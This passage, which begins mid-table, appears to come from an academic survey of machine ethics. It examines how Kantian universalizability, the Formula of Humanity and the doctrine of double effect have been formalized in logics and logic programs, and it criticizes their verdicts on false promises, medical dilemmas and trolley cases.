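| Causation | $\text{Causes}(\phi,\psi) \vdash \phi \rightarrow \psi$ | If an action causes something and the agent does it, that thing is true. |
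| Consistency | $\text{Wills}(a,\phi) \vdash \neg\text{Wills}(a,\neg\phi)$ | Nobody wills both a thing and its opposite. |
| Entailment | $\phi \rightarrow \psi \vdash \text{Wills}(a,\phi) \rightarrow \text{Wills}(a,\psi)$ | Whoever wills something wills what it implies. |
| Necessity | $\vdash \text{Wills}(a,\phi) \rightarrow \text{Alive}(a)$ | Only the living can will anything. |
| Purpose | $\text{For}(\phi,\psi) \vdash \phi \wedge \text{Wills}(a,\psi)$ | Acting on a maxim means doing the action and willing the purpose. |
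| Means | $\text{For}(\phi,\psi) \vdash \text{Causes}(\phi,\psi)$ | Acting on a maxim implies that the action brings about the purpose. |

(The necessity rule is one instance of a more general rule that willing has preconditions.) If $\Gamma$ is a list of facts about the world and $\bot$ is a contradiction, the test for an agent $a$ is:

$$\Gamma \vdash \text{Perm}(M) \iff \Gamma,\ \text{Wills}(a,UL(M)) \wedge \text{Wills}(a,M) \nvdash \bot$$

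A maxim is permissible if and only if the agent can will both the maxim and its universal law without contradiction. An action is obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible. The rules contain no terms for promises or killing, so anything specific to a case has to come from the facts.

### Promising, killing and helping

For the false promise, Olson uses three facts:

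- Somebody other than Karli also wills to have travel money.
- A promise to repay brings in the money only if the lender believes it.
- Lenders believe promises to repay only if nobody makes a false one.

Karli wills the universal law. Because somebody else wants travel money, the law implies that this person makes a false promise, so by the entailment rule Karli wills that someone makes a false promise. She therefore also wills that no lender believes promises and that her own promise to Jan does not bring her the money. By the consistency rule, she does not will that the promise brings her the money. But she also wills her maxim, which by the means rule implies that the promise does bring her the money, so she wills that it does. This is a contradiction, so the maxim is impermissible.

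In another case, Karli plans to murder Jan, the rival candidate for a job, to be hired over her and keep the job securely. Because the purpose names Jan, the universal law covers every pair of rivals. In this case, murder secures a job only for people whom nobody murders, and somebody wills to be hired over Karli. Under the universal law, that person murders Karli, so murdering Jan would not secure the job. By contrast, a surgeon may cut a willing patient to save the patient's life, because this would still work if every surgeon did it.

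In the last case, Karli decides never to help anyone so that she has time for leisure. Everyone wants leisure, so under the universal law nobody helps anybody. Olson adds that no one can stay alive without some help from others, as infants show. Karli therefore wills that she is not alive. But her maxim includes willing something, which only the living can do, so she also wills that she is alive.

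Olson sorts duties by the kind of contradiction involved. In the false promise and murder cases, the contradiction concerns whether the action achieves its purpose. Kantians call this a contradiction in conception, and it yields a perfect duty, which prohibits the action altogether for that purpose. Olson notes that some philosophers classify murder differently. In the case of never helping, the contradiction concerns something that willing itself requires. This is a contradiction in the will, and it yields an imperfect duty to help sometimes and to some extent.

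### Problems with the proofs

The premise about trust is much too strong, because it implies that a single false promise destroys all belief in promises. By the purpose rule, Karli makes a false promise if she acts on her maxim. That promise alone is enough to make nobody believe promises, so it can't bring her the money. The contradiction follows without the universal law, so the proof never uses the idea it was supposed to demonstrate. If the facts also record that someone has made a false promise, the logic forbids Karli to borrow money even if she honestly promises to repay it.

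Olson concedes that promising survives occasional breaches and that the logic can't express this with only "all" and "some". Future versions would need quantifiers such as "few" and "most". The other facts would then have to change too, because one more person who wants travel money would not be enough to ruin trust. The program would need an estimate of how many people share Karli's purpose.

The duty to help has a different problem. Because obligations apply to maxims, Olson's proof shows that Karli ought to help somebody for the sake of her own leisure. Olson summarizes this as a duty to help, leaving out the purpose, and doesn't discuss the difference. But leisure is not the purpose Kant had in mind, and one of the main arguments for the logic is that it evaluates purposes as well as actions. Helping people also tends to use up leisure. If one of the facts is that helping produces no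 leisure, the means rule makes the obligatory maxim contradictory and therefore also impermissible.

The duty is also very weak. Suppose Karli decides not to help Jan, who is drowning, because she would rather relax. Jan is named only in the action, so the universal law is that everyone who wants leisure fails to help somebody. People can tolerate that law, so the maxim passes. Olson had used the example of a drowning child to argue that omissions matter morally.

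Some murders also pass the test. If Karli kills Jan out of hatred, wanting only Jan's death, the killing achieves its purpose however many other people do the same. A contradiction arises only if the facts include somebody who wants Karli dead. The test permits any action that does not lead to a contradiction, so every missing fact works in the agent's favour.

The entailment rule has a more technical flaw. Olson applies it to any "if" statement that the facts make true, and in classical logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. Suppose the facts include that Karli has no travel money. Then "if Karli has travel money, she has none" is true, so by the rule anyone who wills that she has it also wills that she doesn't. Every maxim for getting the money then fails, including finding a job. Olson's example avoids this only because its list of facts leaves out that Karli is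 short of money.

One could repair the rule by letting the agent take only general laws into the imagined world, such as a law about how trust works. But the proof about promising also needs a particular fact, that someone else wants travel money, so a programmer would have to decide which particular facts to allow.

### Singh's proofs in Isabelle

Singh had already formalized the same principle in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs and can find some automatically. She started from an existing implementation of Carmo and Jones's logic of conditional obligation and added the Formula of Universal Law as an axiom, in about 100 lines of code. Her maxims have three parts: circumstances, an act and a goal. For the false promise, the circumstances are that the agent is short of money, the act is promising to repay a loan without meaning it, and the goal is quick cash. A maxim is effective if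 its goal comes about when the agent wills the maxim and not otherwise. A maxim is prohibited if it would not be effective when everyone willed it.

Singh's proof that lying is wrong uses a better premise about trust than Olson's, namely that if everyone utters a particular falsehood, nobody believes it. One liar wouldn't have this effect, so here the proof depends on universalizing the lie. The same premise doesn't rule out jokes, because they can amuse people without being believed. Singh also derives Korsgaard's conclusion that one may lie to a murderer who conceals his intentions.

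The software also revealed a problem that philosophers hadn't discussed. The axiom makes the whole logic inconsistent if it applies to maxims whose circumstances already contain the act and the goal, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast." Singh therefore restricts the axiom to well-formed maxims, arguing that the others could not guide anybody's action.

She tested her version on eight properties that a Kantian logic should have, such as never producing contradictory obligations. It passed all eight. A 1976 formalization by Moshe Kroy passed two, and the underlying logic without her axiom passed none. But she checked her version against these tests while writing it, so the comparison mostly shows that she met her own specification.

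Olson's main criticism is that Singh's definition of effectiveness does not capture causation. It requires the goal to occur together with willing the maxim, whereas Olson's means rule requires the action to cause the goal. Singh's version also doesn't distinguish perfect from imperfect duties. A better system might combine Singh's premise about trust with Olson's treatment of causes.

### Checking the facts separately

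Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, divide the work differently. They use logic only to state what would have to be true for an action to be ethical, and leave observation to settle whether it is true. An agent's action plan is $C(a) \Rightarrow_a A(a)$, which means that agent $a$ regards the reasons $C$ as justifying the action $A$. The plan passes their generalization principle if and only if:

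$$\Diamond_a P\big(\forall x\,(C(x) \Rightarrow_x A(x)) \wedge C(a) \wedge A(a)\big)$$

Here $P$ means "it is physically possible that", and $\Diamond_a$ means "$a$ can rationally believe that". In words, the agent must be able to rationally believe that everyone could adopt the plan while her own reasons still applied and she acted on them.

Their example is somebody who steals a watch from an open display because she wants one and can get away with it. Substituting these reasons into the formula gives a test proposition. They argue that it is false because if everyone stole under these conditions, shops would install security and she could no longer get away with it. One could gather evidence for this by asking shopkeepers what they would do. Similarly, whether an ambulance may use its siren on every trip, just to arrive sooner, depends on whether other drivers would start to ignore sirens.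 In his short paper in Nerode and Liu's collection, Hooker adds that a separate system can evaluate the test propositions in advance, so a robot only needs to store the rules that passed.

This approach lets people investigate how much lying trust can survive, instead of assuming that one lie destroys all trust. However, the formula is too easy to satisfy if read literally. It is physically possible that everyone would steal under these conditions but hardly anyone wants a watch. Shops would then not bother with security, and the thief would pass the test. Kim and colleagues evidently mean to hold people's actual desires fixed, but the formula doesn't require it.

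### Describing the maxim

Many harmless maxims also stop working when everyone adopts them. Suppose Karli drives to work at six to avoid the traffic. If everyone who wanted to avoid the traffic did the same, the roads would be full at six. In Olson's logic, this maxim fails the same way the false promise does, although leaving early isn't wrong. Olson doesn't discuss such cases.

The usual reply is that she has described her maxim badly. Her maxim is really to travel when the roads are quiet, and if everyone did that, people would spread their trips over the day. Singh reports a similar exchange about a man who marries the man he wants to share his life with. Critics take his maxim to be that, as a man, he will marry a man, and they say that Kant's test forbids this because sexual reproduction would stop if all men did the same. Kantians answer that his maxim is to marry the person he loves,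 which passes. Both replies are reasonable, but people look for a better description because they already think the verdict is wrong, and a program has no such judgment to prompt it to look.

A bad maxim can also pass if its description is narrow enough. Singh's example is "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." Few people are called John Doe, so trust survives even if all of them lie. She acknowledges this limitation of her system and suggests that future work could develop heuristics for deciding which circumstances are morally relevant.

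Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims to avoid this problem, and replacing names with variables removes the reference to John Doe. But the logic does not generalize descriptions, so someone could write the narrow condition into the purpose instead. For example, Karli could promise falsely in order to buy a left-handed bassoon. Olson intends later versions to allow for a few lies without trust being destroyed. This maxim would then pass, because hardly anyone shares her purpose. Olson concedes that the program may permit Jan's murder if it describes the act, accurately, as destroying a collection of cells. He accepts that choosing the right description probably takes moral judgement, so the logic reduces the moral intuition that people must supply but may not eliminate it.

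Kim and colleagues say that a plan should contain the most general conditions that the agent takes to justify the action. The thief's plan therefore refers to an item in a shop rather than a watch, because she would take anything she wanted and could get away with. This also deals with John Doe, who would presumably still lie if he had a different name. The requirement works less well for machines. If a programmer writes a robot that lies only to customers called John Doe, that condition is part of the robot's policy, and there is no more general condition behind it.

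### The Formula of Humanity

The Formula of Humanity seems to explain more naturally what is wrong with Karli's promise. As *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023) puts it, she deceives Jan into a situation Jan has not consented to. This explanation doesn't depend on what would happen if other people lied too.

Berreby and colleagues included the formula in their 2017 Event Calculus framework. With simpler names, their rule is:

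```
forbidden(A) :- action(A), consequence(A, E), involves_people(E),
                not aim(A, E).
```

The program forbids an action if it causes any event that involves people and is not the action's aim. In the medical dilemma, the doctor aims to cure, but all three treatments also kill some patients, so the program forbids all three.

Their explanation of the rule refers to an impact on people, but the code checks only whether an event involves them. In the medical example, leaving a patient unchanged also counts as an event that involves him, so the program would forbid a treatment that cured 99 patients and left one unchanged. The rule also doesn't test whether the aim is good. The program would permit the doctor to give a drug that killed everybody if killing them was her aim.

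Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, stay closer to Kant's wording. Their models record an action's goals, what causes what, and who is affected for better or worse. An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects her positively and none affects her negatively. The action is permissible if everyone whom it treats as a means is also treated as an end:

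$$\bigwedge_{p}\big(\text{Means}(p) \rightarrow \text{End}(p)\big)$$

They offer two readings of "means". On the narrow reading, an action treats a person as a means if something that affects her helps to bring about the goal. On the broad reading, it is enough that a direct consequence of the action affects her. Diverting a runaway tram from five people towards one is permissible on the narrow reading, because the one person's death does nothing to save the five, but impermissible on the broad reading.

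Here is how these tests apply to the medical dilemma, assuming that only cures and deaths affect patients and that the doctor's goals are the cures that actually happen:

| Treatment | 2017 rule | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | forbids | permits | forbids |
| Beta | forbids | permits | forbids |
| Gamma | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| Cures 99, leaves one unchanged | forbids | permits | permits |

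The narrow reading rules out Gamma because the patients who die under it supply organs for the others. Lindner and Bentzen also propose a "meritorious principle" for choosing among permissible actions, which selects the one whose goals benefit the most people. On the narrow reading, the doctor should therefore choose Beta, which no weighting of cures and deaths could select.

Lindner and Bentzen introduced the meritorious principle for a case in which Bob lets Alice drown. He doesn't use her for anything, so both rescuing her and ignoring her pass the main test, but the meritorious principle requires the rescue. It is more demanding than Olson's duty to help others sometimes, because it applies to every choice. Kant also thought that people have a duty to develop their talents, which Lindner and Bentzen say they can't represent. A lazy life and an artist's life both benefit Bob, so nothing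 in the model favours the artist's.

The test can forbid actions that harm nobody. Suppose Bob gives Alice flowers only because Celia will be happy to see her pleased. He uses Alice as a means, and her happiness is not among his goals, so the test forbids the gift, even though utilitarianism and the doctrine of double effect would both allow it. If he adds Alice's happiness to his goals, the gift is permissible. By the same reasoning, a passenger may take a taxi only if the driver's earnings are among her goals.

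The result therefore depends heavily on the doctor's goals, which a programmer enters by hand. The definition doesn't require that a goal be achieved. If the programmer lists a cure for every patient among the goals, the doctor treats all of them as ends, including those who die, and both readings permit all three treatments. The goal is reasonable, since a good doctor does hope to cure everyone, but it lets her use the dead patients' organs because she had hoped to cure them. The result also depends on whom the programmer lists as affected. If the programmer records that receiving an experimental drug in itself affects a patient, a patient whom it fails to cure counts as a means and not an end, and both readings forbid even the treatment that cures 99. Olson similarly objects that the notion of being affected is informal and subjective.

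Neither formalization represents consent. Kim and colleagues come closer with a principle of autonomy based on the same formula. It forbids a plan that the agent must rationally believe to be inconsistent with another person's ethical plan, unless that person has given informed consent. The principle allows you to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car she hasn't noticed. Her plan was to cross if no car was coming, so stopping her doesn't conflict with it. Kim and colleagues extend the principle to cases such as throwing a bomb into a crowd, where the agent knows that somebody will suffer but not who.

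The doctor is in a similar position, because she knows that some of her hundred patients will die but not which ones. Without the patients' consent, all three treatments violate the principle. But Kim and colleagues hold that people who consent to a risk, such as volunteers in drug trials, make it part of their own plans. If the patients understand and accept the risks, the treatments no longer conflict with what they have decided to do. To apply this version, a program would need to know what the doctor told her patients and what they agreed to.

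## The doctrine of double effect as a formal test

The doctrine of double effect offers another way to judge a doctor who knows that some of her patients will die. It applies to actions that do both good and harm, and it goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. In the version that Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, set out to program, such an action is permissible only if it meets four conditions:

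1. The action is good or neutral in itself.
2. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
3. The agent intends only the good effect.
4. The good effect is at least as great as the bad one.

A doctor who gives a dying patient enough morphine to stop his pain, knowing that it may shorten his life, can meet all four conditions. If she gives it to kill him so that he will stop suffering, she fails the second and third.

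The doctrine is a principle, since it names no particular action, but a program can't apply it without rules and values as well. The first condition needs rules about which actions are wrong in themselves, and the fourth needs values for comparing effects. The program also needs a causal trace to check the second condition and a record of what the agent intends to check the third.

### The switch and the push

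The standard test cases come from the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley is heading for five workmen who can't get off the track. In the switch case, somebody can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the push case, there is no switch, but somebody on a bridge can push a man onto the track, where the trolley will kill him and stop.

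Diverting the trolley and pushing the man off the bridge each kill one person and save five, yet most people accept the first and reject the second. The doctrine explains why. The five would be just as safe if the side track were empty, so the death there is a side effect. On the bridge, the collision with the man saves them. Berreby and colleagues count pushing as neutral in itself, unlike stealing or lying, so the push passes the first condition, but it fails the second and third.

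In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) say that one reason to program the doctrine is that it fits ordinary moral judgement. They cite a large study by Marc Hauser and colleagues in which people's answers followed the doctrine regardless of their background. They also cite an experiment in which people judged a robot's choice differently from a human's, so people may not want a machine to make the choice they would accept from a person at a trolley switch.

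### Causal order in place of intention

The 2017 framework by Berreby and colleagues encodes the doctrine in three rules. With simpler names, they are:

```
forbidden(A) :- action(A), bad(A).
forbidden(A) :- action(A), consequence(A, E1), consequence(E1, E2),
                bad(E1), good(E2).
forbidden(A) :- fails_cost_test(A).
```

The first rule forbids actions that are bad in themselves. The second forbids an action if it causes a bad event that leads to a good one. The third forbids an action whose harms outweigh its benefits. No rule mentions intention, because Berreby and colleagues treat using an event as a means as equivalent to intending it. The second rule therefore has to cover both the condition on means and the condition on intention.

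In the medical dilemma, the rules give these verdicts:

| Treatment | With helpfulness | With the right to life |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | forbidden: more deaths than cures | permitted |
| Beta | permitted | permitted |
| Gamma | forbidden: deaths supply organs for cures | forbidden for the same reason |

Alpha passes under the right to life because the 65 patients it leaves unchanged then count as goods.

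The printed program would not produce the first of these verdicts. Its third rule refers to the cost test as `benefitsCosts`, but the paper defines the test as `benCosts`. No rule defines `benefitsCosts`, so a solver can never derive that an action fails it, and the third rule never applies. As printed, the program permits Alpha under helpfulness. The published table lists Alpha as forbidden, so Berreby and colleagues presumably ran a version with the right name. Many programming languages would report an undefined name as an error, but here, because of negation as failure, the mistake results in a permission. Beta and Gamma still get the right verdicts, so testing only those two would not reveal the mistake.

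Replacing intention with causal order also changes the doctrine. A doctor who gives Beta because she wants 25 people dead passes all three rules, since their deaths lead to nothing good. The program can also wrongly forbid Beta. If one of those deaths frees a hospital bed in which somebody else recovers, a bad event has led to a good one, and the program forbids Beta even though nobody planned to free the bed that way.

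The 2017 rules can't distinguish between the two trolley cases either. They count only events that an action causes, so they leave out the survival of the five, which is not an event. Flipping the switch and pushing the man each score −1 for the one death, and both fail the test because of that score.

The 2015 program does distinguish the push case from the switch case, because it also has rules for harms that an action prevents. In the push case, the collision with the man prevents the collision with the five. A bad event therefore serves as a means, and the program forbids the push. In the switch case, the collision on the side track prevents nothing, so the program permits the switch.

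Two further rules in the 2015 program are meant for agents who block a good event to achieve something else, such as a nurse who stops one patient's cure so that five others can have the drug. These rules require the blocked event to cause or prevent something. But a blocked event never occurs, and the program assigns consequences only to events that occur, so the rules can never apply. The 2015 program also compares effects in pairs. It forbids an action that kills two people together, saves a hundred in one place and saves one more in another, because the two deaths outweigh the one life saved in the second place. The 2017 version compares totals instead.

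### A logic with belief and intention

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord represent intention directly. Their deontic cognitive event calculus adds operators for mental states and obligations to the Event Calculus. The most important for double effect are:

- $\mathbf{K}(a,t,\phi)$: agent $a$ knows at time $t$ that $\phi$.
- $\mathbf{B}(a,t,\phi)$: $a$ believes at $t$ that $\phi$.
- $\mathbf{I}(a,t,\phi)$: $a$ intends at $t$ that $\phi$.
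- $\mathbf{O}(a,t,\phi,\chi)$: at $t$, if $\phi$ holds, $a$ ought to see to it that $\chi$.

Plain first-order logic, which has only predicates, "and", "not", "all" and the like, could treat knowledge as one more predicate. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord show what goes wrong with a murder case. A detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer. The owner is Moe, but the detective doesn't know that Moe is the killer:

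1. $\mathbf{K}(a, \text{Killer}(\text{owner}(knife)))$
2. $\neg\mathbf{K}(a, \text{Killer}(Moe))$
3. $Moe = \text{owner}(knife)$

All three can be true. But first-order logic allows equal terms to be substituted for each other anywhere, so lines 1 and 3 yield $\mathbf{K}(a, \text{Killer}(Moe))$, which contradicts line 2.

The same mistake about intention would undermine the doctrine. Suppose a robot intends to drop the heaviest object on the bridge onto the track, and doesn't know that this object is a man asleep under a tarpaulin. Substituting "a man" for "the heaviest object" would wrongly imply that the robot intends to drop a man. Their prover prevents substitution inside statements about mental states by replacing each one with a single opaque symbol before first-order reasoning. It then applies separate rules for the operators and repeats the process.

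They criticize earlier logic programs for double effect on this ground, including the one from 2015. The criticism has less force against a program that contains no statements about what agents know or intend, but leaving out intention is itself a drawback.

### Conditions F1 to F4

Let $\Gamma$ be the background knowledge, $\alpha$ the action, $t$ the time of the action and $H$ a time horizon. A function $\mu$ gives each fluent a utility at each moment. The action complies with the doctrine if it meets these conditions:

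- F1: the program can't prove from $\Gamma$ that the agent ought not to do $\alpha$.
- F2: the net utility of $\alpha$ up to $H$ is greater than a threshold $\gamma$.
- F3a: the agent intends at least one good effect, and F2 still holds if the program ignores the other good effects.
- F3b: the program can't prove that the agent intends any bad effect.
- F4: no bad effect is a means to a good one.

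The printed formulas for F1 and for "means" contain errors that reverse their meaning, so this account follows the prose explanations. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord add a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not have to make the choice. They leave it for future work because it requires difficult counterfactual reasoning.

F3a prevents an agent from justifying a harm by benefits it did not intend. F1 and F3b are satisfied by default, so an unrecorded prohibition or bad intention does not count against the agent.

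They tested the conditions on trolley cases with two people on the main track instead of five. Each death has a utility of −1 at every moment after it happens, everything else has a utility of 0, and the threshold is 0.5.

| | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Background formulae | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Check of F4 | passes, 0.49 s | fails, 0.055 s |

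Checking F1, F3a and F3b for both cases together took another 0.57 seconds. The push fails only F4, which is the result they wanted.

The agent's intentions in these runs come from its duties. A formula in $\Gamma$ states that the agent ought to save both people. Under one of the calculus's inference rules, an agent intends to fulfil an obligation if it knows its situation, has the obligation in that situation and believes that it has it. So the agent intends only that the two people survive. The simulations therefore show that the program recognises a well-meaning agent, but they don't test whether F3b detects an ill-meaning one.

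### How F2 counts the people who survive

The formula for F2 is:

$$\Gamma \vdash \sum_{y=t+1}^{H}\Big(\sum_{f\in\alpha_I}\mu(f,y)-\sum_{f\in\alpha_T}\mu(f,y)\Big)>\gamma$$

Here $\alpha_I$ contains the fluents that the action initiates and $\alpha_T$ those that it terminates. On a strict reading, the sum doesn't count saving anyone as a benefit of the switch, because the two people on the main track were never dead and the action can't terminate their being dead. The switch therefore fails whether the program attributes the third person's death to it, which makes the sum negative, or counts only the direct effect, the trolley's change of track, which makes the sum 0.

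The switch passes only if $\alpha_T$ includes deaths that would have happened without the action. Two prevented deaths and one actual death then give $2 - 1 = 1$ at each moment when all three count, which is above the threshold. F3a needs the same reading, because the good effect the agent intends is that the two people do not die. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord ran each case with and without the action and used the simulations to compute F2, so they probably compared the two runs, although the formula doesn't express that comparison.

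Adding up utilities over time also makes early deaths count for more. With a horizon of ten steps, a death at step 3 counts eight times and one at step 6 counts five times. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest that a longer horizon gives a stronger version of the doctrine. This is true of F3b and F4, which then cover more moments. But a longer horizon can make F2 easier to satisfy, since a gain of 0.01 per step passes the threshold of 0.5 after 51 steps.

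### Deleting the man

F4 needs a definition of "means". Govindarajulu and Bringsjord remove everything involved in the bad effect and check whether the good effect still happens. More exactly, a fluent $f$ is a means to a later fluent $g$ if both hold but $g$ stops holding when the program deletes from $\Gamma$ every formula that mentions an entity named in $f$.

In both trolley cases, the bad fluent is `dead(p3)`, so the program deletes every formula about the third person. With the switch, the trolley still turns onto the side track and the other two survive, so the death is a side effect. With the push, nothing is left to stop the trolley and the other two die, so the death is a means of saving them.

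They concede that the definition is imperfect and becomes unintuitive when two events share objects. Their example is hitting a window with a bat. If the program deletes both the bat and the window, no window can break, but we can no longer infer much from that about what the blow did.

The weakness goes beyond this example and affects many medical uses of the doctrine. When a drug cures a patient but also causes her nausea, she appears in both the good and the bad effect. If we delete her, there is nobody to cure, so the definition counts her nausea as a means to her recovery and forbids the drug. It forbids morphine for the dying patient for the same reason.

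The verdict also depends on how the programmer names things. In the medical dilemma, if the program names each patient and helpfulness is the value, F2 rules out Alpha, F4 rules out Gamma, and Beta passes. But the 2017 program by Berreby and colleagues names only groups, and both the deaths and the cures under Beta refer to `group(beta)`. Deleting the group removes the cures along with the deaths, so Beta fails too.

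In the push case, a programmer might record the harm as `hit(trolley, p3)` instead of `dead(p3)`. The program then deletes the trolley as well as the man. Without a trolley the other two people survive, so the collision does not count as a means, and the push passes the test.

### Removing only the harm

In *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, Pereira and Saptawijaya use counterfactuals to tell whether a harm is a means or a side effect. If the agent would have failed to reach the goal had the harm not happened, the harm was a means and the action is impermissible. In *Logic Programming Applied to Machine Ethics*, Saptawijaya and Pereira report using the test to distinguish terror bombing, where civilian deaths are meant to break the enemy's will, from tactical bombing, where they are a side effect of hitting a military target.

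The program evaluates a counterfactual in three steps, which they adapt from Judea Pearl's theory of causation:

1. It finds an explanation for what actually happened and keeps that explanation fixed.
2. It makes the harm false by an intervention that overrides the rules which would normally produce it.
3. It works out whether the goal is still true.

Their example is a forest fire after a lightning strike. If the storm is the only explanation, the fire would not have happened without the lightning, but if there was also a barbecue in the dry leaves, the fire would have happened anyway.

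This method handles the drug correctly, because the intervention removes the patient's nausea without removing the patient. But its verdict also depends on how the harm is described. If a programmer records the harm in the push case as the man's death, the method does not count his death as a means, because his body would still have stopped the trolley and saved the five if he had survived the collision. To get the expected verdict, the programmer has to record the collision itself as the harm.

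Counterfactual tests can also give the wrong answer when an outcome has more causes than it needs, as with the three factories that polluted a river. Suppose someone pushes two men off the bridge together, and either would have been heavy enough to stop the trolley. If a program tests each collision separately, neither counts as necessary, so the push passes the test that harm must not be a means. It also passes the proportionality test, because it saves five people and kills two. The program would then permit pushing two men but forbid pushing one.

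The table shows how each definition classifies the harm. "Causal order" here means the 2015 rules.

| Case | Causal order | Deleting entities | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | side effect | side effect | side effect |
| Push, harm recorded as the collision | means | side effect | means |
| Push, harm recorded as the death | side effect | means | side effect |
| Pushing two men, harm recorded as the collisions | means | side effect | side effect |
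| Drug that cures and sickens one patient | side effect | means | side effect |

Causal order works best if the harm is the collision. It fails in the third row, where the collision is a neutral event that both stops the trolley and causes a separate death, because the death then causes nothing further. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. An agent can claim to have used only the man's bulk and merely foreseen that the trolley would kill him. Deleting the man altogether answers that claim, though crudely.

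### The loop case and triple effect

In the loop case, the side track curves back to the main track, so a diverted trolley would kill the five from the other side if nothing stopped it. A heavy man is standing on the loop, and hitting him would kill him and stop the trolley.

Each definition classifies the death or collision of the man on the loop as it does in the push case. If it counts the man on the bridge as a means, it also counts the man on the loop as one, and the doctrine forbids turning the switch. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that most philosophers and the participants in experiments consider such a diversion permissible. Many people find it odd that a few metres of extra track behind the man should make any moral difference.

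The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect for such cases. She distinguishes acting in order to bring about a harm from acting because it will happen. The person at the switch turns the trolley to get it away from the five. Turning it creates a new danger, that it will come round the loop and hit them, and she goes ahead only because the man will stop it. On Kamm's view, she relies on the man being hit but doesn't intend it. The person on the bridge has no such defence, because he pushes the man so that the trolley will hit him.

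Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe triple effect as allowing harm to serve as a means as long as the agent doesn't explicitly intend it. In their system this would amount to keeping F3b and dropping F4. But F4 is the only condition that the push failed, so without it the program would permit both the push and the loop, the two cases that triple effect was invented to distinguish.

The problem arises because the agent intends to save people, as its duty requires, but no rule makes it intend the steps of its plan. A programmer could add such a rule, so that an agent that pushes a man to stop a trolley also intends the collision. The push would then fail F3b. But the plan in the loop case also fails unless the trolley hits the man, so a simple version of the rule would make the agent intend that collision too. To follow Kamm, a program would have to represent which danger each step responds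 to.

An earlier program by Saptawijaya and Pereira leaves this to the programmer. It forbids intentional killing, which the programmer defines according to the case and which of the two doctrines they want to apply.

### Does intention affect permissibility?

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon doubts that intention belongs in the test at all. In *Exploiting Logic Programming as a Computational Tool to Model Morality*, Saptawijaya and Pereira explain his view that people confuse two uses of a moral principle, deciding whether an action is permissible and assessing how someone made the decision. An action can be permissible even if the person did it for a terrible reason.

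If Beta is the best treatment for the malicious doctor's patients, it seems strange to deny it to them because she hopes that some of them will die. Scanlon would say that she may give it, but that we should think badly of her. On this view, F3b tests agents, and a system that only has to choose actions could do without it. Scanlon accepts that intention sometimes affects permissibility, for example in threats, discrimination, failed attempts and actions that form part of a larger wrongful plan. A robot that collects a patient's keys in order to rob him later is already doing something wrong.

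*On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) presents a later version of the formal doctrine that moves further towards assessing agents. It requires the agent to believe that the action is not forbidden and that it does enough good. A robot that diverts the trolley, wrongly believing that the side track is empty, can now comply, although it kills somebody for too little benefit. This is a sensible way to judge the robot, but it makes the test less useful for deciding whether to let the robot act.

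The 2019 version also makes an exception for self-sacrifice. An agent may use a harm as a means if it knows that only it will suffer the harm, so it may throw itself in front of the trolley. This raises the knife-owner problem again, because a robot may know that the plan will destroy unit 7 without knowing that it is unit 7. Govindarajulu and colleagues therefore want a logic that can express beliefs an agent has about itself as itself, which the simplified calculus they present in 2019 can't yet do.

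### Foreseeing without intending

Double effect requires that an agent can foresee a result of what it intends without intending that result. Many logics of intention rule this out. Olson's logic of maxims, for example, contains the rule that whoever wills something wills what it implies. If diverting the trolley implies that a man will die, anyone who wills the diversion also wills his death. Double effect would then forbid diverting the trolley for the same reason it forbids pushing a man into its path.

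Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, develop a logic without this rule. Their standard example is a patient who goes to have a tooth filled, knowing that it will hurt but not intending to be in pain. They also argue that someone who intends one thing need not intend another that is equivalent to it. Suppose a patient is certain to lose his teeth without treatment and has a 50% chance of losing them with it. He intends to have a 50% chance of saving his teeth but does not intend to have a 50% chance of losing them, although he knows that the two are equivalent.

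They explain this by proposing that people can intend only what they believe they control. They also tie intentions to a decision problem, the agent's question of what to do. An agent can intend a statement only if the statement's subject matter belongs to that question. Two equivalent statements can differ in subject matter, so the agent can intend one without intending the other. The logic keeps some ordinary principles. For example, a rational agent doesn't intend both a thing and its opposite.

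Khaitovich and Özgün do want intentions to extend to known consequences that the agent controls, which causes difficulty in the switch version of the trolley problem. The person at the switch knows that the man on the side track will die if she throws it, and she can spare him by leaving it alone. In the ordinary sense she controls whether he dies, so she would intend his death, and the doctrine would forbid her to throw the switch.

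Another of their examples suggests a narrower sense of control. A citizen intends to pay her taxes but doesn't intend the monarch to spend them on ceremonies, even though she could prevent that by not paying. In this sense, the person at the switch doesn't control what happens once the trolley is on the side track, and the person on the bridge doesn't control what happens once the man is on the main track. Neither sense distinguishes the two cases, so the programmer would have to distinguish them when specifying the decision problem.

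### Reading a system's intentions

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that behaviour and utilities are not enough to apply the doctrine. In their example, two self-driving cars each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. The cars have the same options and the same utility function, but one has learned to like killing dogs and does so whenever it can. That car fails the doctrine, while the other complies.

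They also reject inferring intentions from utilities. Winning a million dollars has high utility for most people, but they don't intend to win it because they know it is out of reach. To verify a system, they require access to at least its intentions and the prohibitions that apply to it. They call this the gray-box requirement.

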